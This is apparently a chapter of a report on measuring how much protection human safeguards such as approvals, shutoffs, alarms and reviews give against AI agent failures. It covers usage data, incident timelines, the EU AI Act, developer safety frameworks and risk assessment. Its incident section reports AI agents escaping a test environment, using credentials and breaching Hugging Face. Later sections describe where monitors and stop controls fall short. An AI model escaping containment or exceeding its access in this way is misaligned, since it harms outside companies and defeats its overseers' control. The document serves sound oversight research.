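A miss rate for prompts covers only the prompts that users are shown. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed the prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed. Almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed nearly anything.

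Suppose the server company's reviewer misses 20% of the bad commands sent for review, and a quarter of all bad commands arise in sessions without approval prompts. The sign-off then fails on 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.40 of bad commands, twice the rate that a test of the reviewer would measure. The company could find this gap with only an access log, by counting the risky commands that ran without an approval request.

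Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It started with sessions its safety system had flagged, and a model rated the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode and the flagged sessions are not a random sample, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, but manual approval did not prevent all serious harm.

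### Why interruptions are not rescues

Users who stop approving each step can still interrupt the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that both automatic approval and interruptions become more common as people gain experience with Claude Code. New users let it run with fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who have completed 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rise from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent before it finishes, asks something or is stopped by the user.

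Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in. It acknowledges another possible explanation, that experienced users attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

Neither explanation justifies giving a shutoff credit for the 9%. Users most often interrupted to give Claude missing technical context or a correction (32%). The next most common reason was that Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much (17%). The published list of reasons is not exhaustive, but it includes none about preventing damage. To earn credit, an interruption has to occur in a failure scenario and before the harm occurs. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so users often have very little time to interrupt, although the longest one in a thousand turns lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026.

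A falling intervention rate is hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, which suggests that staff had less to correct, but they may also have been paying less attention.

Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls made outside Claude Code by agents its customers had built. A tool call is a single action, such as editing a file or sending an email. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where errors are probably hardest to spot. These shares are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes mislabeled calls as having human involvement.

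Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible. If the server company's agent had a similar mix and made 10,000 calls a day, sending only the irreversible ones for approval would give the reviewer 80 requests a day. People in the experiments needed 33 seconds per request with the best display. At that rate, the reviewer would need 44 minutes for the 80 requests, compared with about 92 hours for all 10,000. The saving depends on recognising irreversible actions correctly, and any mistaken for reversible ones would bypass the reviewer.

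### How much review companies use

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed 306 people who build agents, focusing on the 86 whose systems were in production or pilot use, and interviewed 20 development teams. Sixty respondents with deployed systems reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes. The agent takes at most ten steps in 68% of these systems and fewer than five in 47%.

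In the same survey, 74% of systems relied on people to evaluate them. Only 31 respondents answered this question, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 86%. The question was about who checks whether outputs are correct, during development as well as in use, so the figure does not show that 74% of agents need a person's approval before they act. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and should supervise agents while they run.

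The interviews describe the safeguards more clearly. At one company, the agent only recommends repairs to live systems and engineers carry them out, so no repair is made unless a person acts. Two other teams have an AI model rate its confidence in each answer. Experts review the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. The sample lets a team estimate how many errors pass without review.

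Waiting for a reviewer would be practical for most of these systems, since 66% of respondents could tolerate response times of minutes or longer. But Pan and colleagues caution against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They collected their data between April and November 2025, partly through their own professional networks.

### How review load changes with reliability

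Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, calculated how much review an agent needs to reach a chosen level of reliability. They ran 16 agent systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system stated its confidence in its answer. Answers above a confidence threshold went through automatically, and the rest went to human review. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

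reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h,

where c is the share of answers accepted automatically, a is the accuracy of those answers, and h is the share of reviewed cases that people resolve correctly. The researchers chose each threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system passed only if the lower confidence limit of its reliability reached the target.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, the pair mentioned earlier, had nearly equal accuracy but needed different amounts of review to reach the same 76% target. Sonnet 5 needed less because its stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. To predict a reviewer's workload, an analyst therefore needs to know both how often an agent is right and how well it can identify its own doubtful cases.

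No clinician reviewed any of these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would resolve 90% of them correctly. They also calculated the lowest rate at which each system would still pass, which was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. If real reviewers succeeded 75% of the time, Sonnet 5 would pass and GPT-5.4 would fail, even though GPT-5.4 sends more cases to people. The experiments measured how often people detected wrong answers, whereas clinicians must also find the right ones. Those experiments still give reason to measure clinicians' success rate before relying on 90%.

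The reviewers' accuracy also limits the accuracy of the whole system. If people resolve 90% of cases correctly and the agent does worse on the answers it keeps, the combined accuracy cannot exceed 90%. The researchers added a five-point safety margin when they chose thresholds, so even a target of 85% meant sending more than 90% of cases to people. Beyond that point, more review won't help, and a company has to improve its reviewers or its agent.

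*The Stochastic Gap* (2026) found a similar trade-off in the records of a business process. Stricter rules for when an agent must ask a person raised the share of cases completed safely, but also the number of human steps per case. The calculation uses the existing event log, so a company could estimate its review load before building the agent.

### Incident timelines

Usage data rarely show what happens when a serious failure begins. The best-documented recent case involves OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, agents running on them left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In its technical report, OpenAI describes the tests as routine and says the environment was meant to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards to measure the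 models' full abilities.

Related events preceded the July breach. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the models had reached the internet by 26 May and that an internal team noticed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* describes activity from 13 May that an outside researcher discovered months later. The dates of the breach come partly from Hugging Face's timeline, which The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises.

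By contrast, a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 unfolded within seconds. A test car that Uber had fitted with an automated driving system killed a pedestrian while a human operator sat behind the wheel. Appicharla (2026), in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, quotes the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. In the table, "unclear" marks a date or action that cannot be determined from these accounts.

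| Incident | Start | Detection | Human intervention | End | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car hits a pedestrian | 18 March 2018, 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car detects her | Operator looks up about 1 second before impact | Operator steers 0.02 seconds before impact | Impact | NTSB report, 2020 |
| OpenAI agents probe Hugging Face | 13 May 2026 | Unclear when OpenAI noticed; outside researcher in September | Unclear | Unclear | Partly in August, more fully in September |
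| OpenAI agents reach the internet | By 26 May 2026 | Late May, by an internal team | Unclear, but not enough to prevent the July breach | Unclear | August |
| OpenAI agents cause an outage in an internal system | Early July 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | August |
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | About 11 July 2026 | By 16 July at Hugging Face; 20 July at OpenAI | OpenAI moves to contain its agents on 20 July | 13 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |

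### What credit the human safeguards earned

A sign-off would have earned no credit in the July breach because the agents acted without waiting for anyone's approval. Approving each action would hardly have been possible anyway. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from logs covering 9 to 13 July, an average of one every 25 seconds, day and night.

A shutoff had a better chance. The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems and did much of the work within 13 hours. On the timings used earlier for a slow error on a weekday, an operator would have taken 12 hours to detect the attack and three more to decide and act, too late to prevent most of that work. With an alarm after two hours, the operator would have finished in five. But OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until a week after it ended, so nobody used a shutoff in time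 and it received no credit.

OpenAI says the safeguards it uses in its products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. If so, the company already had the technology to alert an operator but was not using it during the tests. An operator on duty with that alarm, a written procedure and a tested way of stopping every agent could have met the conditions for a credit of 0.1. However, OpenAI's claim is weaker evidence than a drill because it is hypothetical and the company has an interest in showing that its products are safe.

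The May warning is more troubling for a grade because the early steps worked. People saw that the models had reached the internet, and they had about six weeks before the July breach. OpenAI later acknowledged that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Repairing the weakness found in May would not have prevented the breach, because the agents exploited a different one in July. Suspending the tests, or running them only with an alarm and an operator on duty, might have prevented it. Human monitoring therefore deserves credit for detection in May, but the safeguard as a whole deserves none in this scenario, because no intervention stopped the breach.

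AI agents show a similar gap between noticing an error and correcting it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed benchmark runs by groups of agents, using an AI model to annotate them. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In 31% of all the runs, a problem was flagged but no response corrected it. The errors typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run, so a person who promptly received the evidence against them would often have had most of the run left to act.

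In Tempe, the system could not trigger emergency braking to reduce the force of a collision and was designed to rely on the operator to step in. The car was travelling at 45 miles an hour, or about 20 metres a second, and detected the pedestrian from roughly 110 metres away. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard can stop from that speed in about 60 metres, so an attentive operator who saw the pedestrian as early as the car did would have had enough time to stop. The actual operator looked up with about 20 metres left, which the car would cover before she could react.

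An attentive operator might deserve some credit in that scenario, although 28% of drivers in the earlier test-track experiment crashed with their eyes on the road. The operator in Tempe deserves none, because the NTSB found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. An analyst should treat such prolonged distraction as exposure time rather than as a momentary lapse. A company could shorten that time by checking operators' attention while they work. The NTSB listed Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators among the contributing causes.

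### Why incidents do not give a failure rate

These cases do not show that human safeguards nearly always fail, because people hear about incidents mainly when the safeguards did fail. Suppose agents begin 100 harmful runs a year across many companies, and people stop 90 of them in time. If the companies publish eight of the ten failures but only two of the 90 successes, the public record will show a 20% success rate when the true rate is 90%.

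Records of successful interventions tend to stay in private logs. Anthropic keeps an internal log of misbehaviour by its agents and has published three examples of harmful actions that auto mode's automatic check blocked inside the company. One would have destroyed the work of hundreds of processors that were training models. The examples show that near misses happen, but Anthropic chose them to promote the check, so they are weak evidence of how often people or software succeed in stopping harmful actions.

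This selection also makes public incidents unsuitable for updating an estimate. The earlier calculation weighted the predicted operator failure rate of 0.118 as four drills. Adding one publicised failure as a fifth drill would raise the estimate to (4 × 0.118 + 1) ÷ 5 = 0.29. Unpublicised successes would be left out, so the estimate could only go up. Incidents are better used to find missing failure scenarios, such as agents that leave a test environment, and to check which step of a rescue failed.

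Some failures remain unknown to the company responsible. Outside researchers have linked OpenAI's agents to activity affecting a dormant German wiki and RubyGems, a repository of software packages. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after third parties reported them publicly. The number of disclosed incidents therefore depends partly on how thoroughly outsiders search for them.

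An analyst also has to distinguish the date of disclosure from the date of detection. The public learned in August that OpenAI's models had reached the internet in May, but an internal team had noticed at the time. Treating August as the date of detection would overstate how long the problem went unnoticed by about three months. It would also suggest the wrong remedy, a faster alarm, when people already had the warning and needed a rule for when to stop the tests.

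## What AI laws and developers' frameworks require of human safeguards

AI laws and the safety policies that AI developers publish now include rules about when people must step in. These rules show what companies have promised or will have to do, which may differ from what their staff do. An analyst grading a human safeguard can check whether each document contains an estimate of the risk the safeguard removes, a limit on how long a failure may last, and conditions for crediting a person's action.

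### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it, and stop the system safely with a button or a similar procedure. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

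These duties cover most of the steps of a rescue, but Article 14 doesn't specify how quickly a person must be able to stop the system or how often they must succeed. It only requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The testers in Anthropic's study approved 86% of the dangerous commands, and they could have done so even with every ability Article 14 lists.

Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. The second check adds much less if the second person can see the first's answer.

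The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The National Law Review reported the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Separate rules cover the most powerful general-purpose models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) explains that a developer can show that it complies by signing the EU's Code of Practice and giving the EU AI Office a safety framework that meets the Code's criteria. The Code's Safety and Security chapter calls for developers to estimate the probability and severity of large-scale harms, but they can give a rating in words, such as "moderate". The chapter lists the level of human oversight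 among the factors that affect risk. Developers must also leave a safety margin in case someone bypasses or disables a safeguard.

The chapter's deadlines apply to reporting. A developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and up to 15 days to report some other harms, counted from when it learns that the model was involved. A shutoff that had been broken for 60 days without causing an incident would not trigger any of these deadlines.

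California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vague, because a promise to keep a reviewer's miss rate below 20% is much easier to break than a promise of appropriate oversight.

### What three developers promise

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities that could lead to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, models at the framework's High capability level need safeguards before release, and models at its Critical level also need them during development. An internal advisory group judges whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's management makes the final decision.

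That decision is a sign-off for a whole model. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but gives no probability. ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the safeguard sections for not stating a level of assurance. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported in August 2026 that the company was revising the framework.

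OpenAI also published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit the California and EU rules. The framework covers models that OpenAI has released. In some cases, where the risk comes from getting around oversight, it also covers models used only inside the company.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to retest a model's capabilities at fixed intervals and after set increases in computing power. This limited how old an assessment could get, but the requirement didn't limit how long a safeguard could stay broken. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that version with one built around published Risk Reports and safety roadmaps. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

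Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets capability levels that call for more protection. For models that might pursue aims of their own, it describes these levels as "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and doesn't say how much risk is acceptable. A manual shutoff would matter most for such models.

| Document | Does it estimate the risk a human safeguard removes? | Does it limit how long a failure may last? | Does it set conditions for crediting human action? |
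|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No, but oversight must be in proportion to the risk | No | Partly: it lists what overseers must be able to do, but no success rate |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | No, developers estimate overall risk, in words if they prefer | No, the deadlines are for reporting incidents | No specific conditions, though safeguards in general must be robust |
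| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | No | No fixed time, though it promises to halt development in some cases | Partly: it describes goals for safeguards, but no measurable thresholds |
| OpenAI, rules and proposals since August 2026 | No published figure | Yes, for alerts and stops during training | Partly: someone on call, a time limit and an automatic pause |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | No figure in version 2.2; version 3 relies on Risk Reports | Version 2.2 set intervals for testing models; version 3 weakened the promise to pause | No measurable threshold in version 2.2 |
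| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | No | No firm promise to halt | Partly: it considers whether people can still monitor a model's reasoning |

### OpenAI's time limits

OpenAI introduced the most specific time limits after the Hugging Face breach. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring software raises a concern. If the alert suggests a breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

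The stop itself should be quick. OpenAI says its "Control Room" can halt further output from models used in research within 35 seconds of an instruction. The company built this control into the computers that run the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team to create its own. Together the three limits allow

30 minutes + 30 minutes + 35 seconds ≈ 61 minutes.

That is quick enough for many slow errors, but even the 35 seconds would be too long for the fast error at the server company, which does its damage in five seconds. The limit also covers only the model's output, so a program the model has already started may keep running.

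OpenAI replayed the recorded Hugging Face activity through its new monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the original breach of Hugging Face. If staff had taken the full 30 minutes to respond, they could have stopped the agents about an hour after the escape. The result supports crediting the software with detection, but it is weaker evidence about the staff, because a replay cannot show whether they would have understood the alert, and OpenAI built the system knowing what had happened.

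In one real case, in September 2026, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration mistake. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Whether an analyst could credit the shutoff depends on how they define the harm. It was too late to prevent the model from reaching the internet, but a person still had a chance to prevent a break-in at another company. One prompt response is also little evidence of reliability.

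The rule for uncertain alerts may matter more than the speed. Under OpenAI's rule, an operator who is unsure about an alert pauses the agent, which with an ordinary shutoff would keep running while they hesitated. The company has since proposed pausing a training run automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. A similar rule at the server company would solve the weekend problem described earlier. The alarm sounds on Friday night, 12 hours into the slow error, and the agent would stop 30 minutes later instead of running until Monday. That stop would be credited to the automatic control, but the person's judgment would still matter because they could answer an alert and wrongly dismiss it.

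### Safety cases

The proposed automatic pause comes from OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI wants companies to produce similar documents before they start or continue frontier reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

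Stelling and colleagues describe three common arguments in AI safety cases: the model cannot do the dangerous thing, safeguards would prevent harm even if it could, or the model is unlikely to try. A human safeguard belongs in the argument about safeguards. For its slow error, the server company might claim that the operator will stop the agent in time on at least 90% of occasions. It would support the claim with smaller ones, each with its own evidence:

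- The alarm uses billing data that the agent cannot change, as the access settings show.
- Someone is always available to answer the alarm, as the staff rota shows.
- The shutoff stops every copy of the agent and its scheduled jobs, as monthly tests confirm.
- Operators succeed in realistic drills, with 29 successes in a row if the company wants 95% confidence in the 90% figure.

If the rota has a gap at weekends, readers of the safety case can see that the main claim is no longer supported, which they could not tell from a promise of "appropriate human oversight".

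The proposal relies on several human sign-offs before training, which 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (in Chinese). After the training team writes the safety case, another employee looks for flaws in it, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissent report, and the team must respond. Senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. The company must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone later finds a problem that might undermine the safety case.

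Three vetoes offer less protection than they seem to if all three reviewers rely on the same document. Suppose each reviewer would approve a dangerous run 30% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, all three would approve it 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. THERP's formula for high dependence gives 0.3 × 0.65 × 0.65, or about 13%. The dissent report could reduce dependence by giving reviewers a second view of the evidence, particularly if its author has access to the original data.

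The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, so they don't apply once customers or employees are using a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said in November that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

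The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the proposal but doubts that following all of it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would give vetoes to the board and technical staff as well, so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management. He also wants companies to record an incident whenever a model attempts something harmful, even if a safeguard stops it. These records would help with grading because they would include the cases where a safeguard worked, which public incident reports usually leave out.

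### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance.

For each criterion, the researchers compared a framework's text with a checklist and scored it 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the groups and another for governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

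Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have reached 51%, so developers could improve considerably by adopting methods their competitors already use. Companies scored especially low on showing that their safeguards work.

| What the framework should contain | Scores |
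|---|---|
| Evidence that security against theft or escape of the model is good enough | Amazon 50%; eight of 12 at 10% or less |
| Evidence that safeguards against misuse are good enough | No company above 25% |
| Evidence that protections against loss of control are good enough | OpenAI 50%; the other 11 almost all at 10% or less |
| Numerical thresholds for safeguards against misuse | No company above 10% |
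| Outside verification of safeguards against misuse | OpenAI and G42 25%; almost absent elsewhere |
| A policy to halt development if safeguards fall short | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI 50%; most others 25% or less |

The last row shows why firm wording matters in a company's promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that developers' policies set conditions for halting development and deployment, but Stelling and colleagues judged most of those commitments unclear or not binding. xAI, for example, says only that it "may" shut a system down.

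Without a threshold, it is also hard to know when a human safeguard has become too weak. Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing a measure of risk with a measure of control, so that the safeguard must meet a stricter requirement once the risk reaches a certain level. Suppose the server company will accept an expected loss of up to $0.5 million a year. The loss in the running example is $2 million times the reviewer's failure probability, so that probability must be no more than 0.25. If the agent starts making errors twice as often, the limit falls to 0.125. The company would know in advance that such an increase required it to improve the review or restrict the agent.

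The scores measure what companies publish, not the safeguards themselves. A company may do more than it publishes or fail to keep its promises, and a clear threshold can still be too lenient. The study also has no separate category for safeguards that depend on people. Its percentages are ordinal, like the scores in failure mode and effects analysis, and the gap between Anthropic's 34% and OpenAI's 33% means little. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

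Anthropic's score is for version 2.2, which the company has since replaced. OpenAI has also begun to address the lack of outside verification. In November 2026, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems.

### Probabilistic risk assessment adapted for AI

Probabilistic risk assessment is the method behind the scenario calculations used in nuclear safety. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) changes the method because AI systems lack long failure records and cannot be divided into parts with known failure rates.

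1. List possible hazards systematically. Assessors go through the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular subjects, the tools and access it has, and the areas of life it could affect. This makes them less likely to consider only the dangers that people already discuss.
2. Trace the pathways to harm. They work forwards from a feature of the system to its possible effects and backwards from a harm to its possible causes.
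3. Break complicated scenarios into smaller parts and estimate the likelihood and severity of the harm. They use broad bands, often a factor of ten wide, and compare each case with reference examples.
4. Record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate.
5. Compare the estimates with test results and reports from other assessments, and revise them where they disagree. The pathways also suggest what to test next.
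6. Combine the estimates into a report card, which decision-makers use alongside other evidence.

A human safeguard can appear in step 2 of this method, as a point where a person could interrupt the pathway. Step 3 then needs a band for how often that person would fail, given that the earlier safeguards have failed. Conditions such as "the reviewer sees the full command" fit naturally in step 4. A person can also create a pathway, for example by shutting off a working agent and causing an outage.

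Broad bands show the uncertainty, but the uncertainty grows quickly when the analyst combines several bands. For example, the server company might know each input for its slow error only to within a factor of ten.

| Input | Band |
|---|---|
| Slow errors per year | 3 to 30 |
| Probability that the filter fails | 0.03 to 0.3 |
| Probability that the reviewer fails | 0.1 to 1 |
| Probability that the operator fails | 0.03 to 0.3 |

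Multiplying all the lowest values gives 0.00027 losses a year, and multiplying all the highest gives 2.7, 10,000 times as many. The four inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If every value within a band is equally likely on a logarithmic scale and the four inputs are independent, the middle 95% of results runs from about one loss in 490 years to one in three years. If a risk report gave only the original estimate of one loss in 50 years, that estimate would look far more certain than it is.

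### Risk tiers

Tiers avoid most of this arithmetic. A developer tests what a model can do, assigns it to a tier and applies the safeguards required for that tier. Under the EU Code, developers are expected to define such tiers, and OpenAI's High and Critical levels are an example. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI judged that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The decision to require stronger safeguards did not depend on an estimate of how often an attack would happen.

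Setting a tier by capability resembles the NRC's practice of assuming that an operator always fails. Both methods determine how much protection a system needs before anyone counts on a person to provide some of it, so an optimistic estimate of human performance cannot make a dangerous model look safe.

The weakness of a tier is that it doesn't change when a safeguard gets worse. If the server company's reviewer went from missing 20% of bad commands to missing 95%, the agent would stay in the same tier while the expected loss rose from $0.4 million to $1.9 million a year. A probabilistic assessment would reflect the change if someone updated the estimate. The two methods can work together if the tier sets the required performance and tests show whether the people meet it.

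### The dispute over numbers

Supporters of numerical estimates argue that such estimates expose assumptions. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a safety assessment may be worthless if an assumption behind it is wrong, and that many current assessments don't document their assumptions well enough for anyone to check. Stelling and colleagues add that a company without a stated risk limit still accepts some level of risk, because its choice of safeguards implies one. If the company publishes a limit, outsiders can question it and notice if the company later relaxes it.

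Critics reply that a number can look rigorous without good evidence behind it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, found that the specific quantitative thresholds in the first version of Anthropic's policy lacked rigorous justification. xAI's definition of a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack raises a similar question, because the figures are precise but don't give an acceptable probability. Cohere leaves the risk of autonomous AI out of its framework because it considers the research methods too immature, which avoids false precision but leaves the company without a plan for the risk.

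The critics' case is strongest for catastrophes that have never happened and weaker for a reviewer's miss rate, which a company can measure. If a reviewer misses 20 of 100 planted commands, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 13% to 29%, so the sign-off removes about 71% to 87% of the risk in the scenarios it covers. That share doesn't depend on how many errors the agent makes or how much harm each one does, so it remains useful even when the total risk is uncertain by a factor of 100. However, the measurement applies only to conditions like those in the test.
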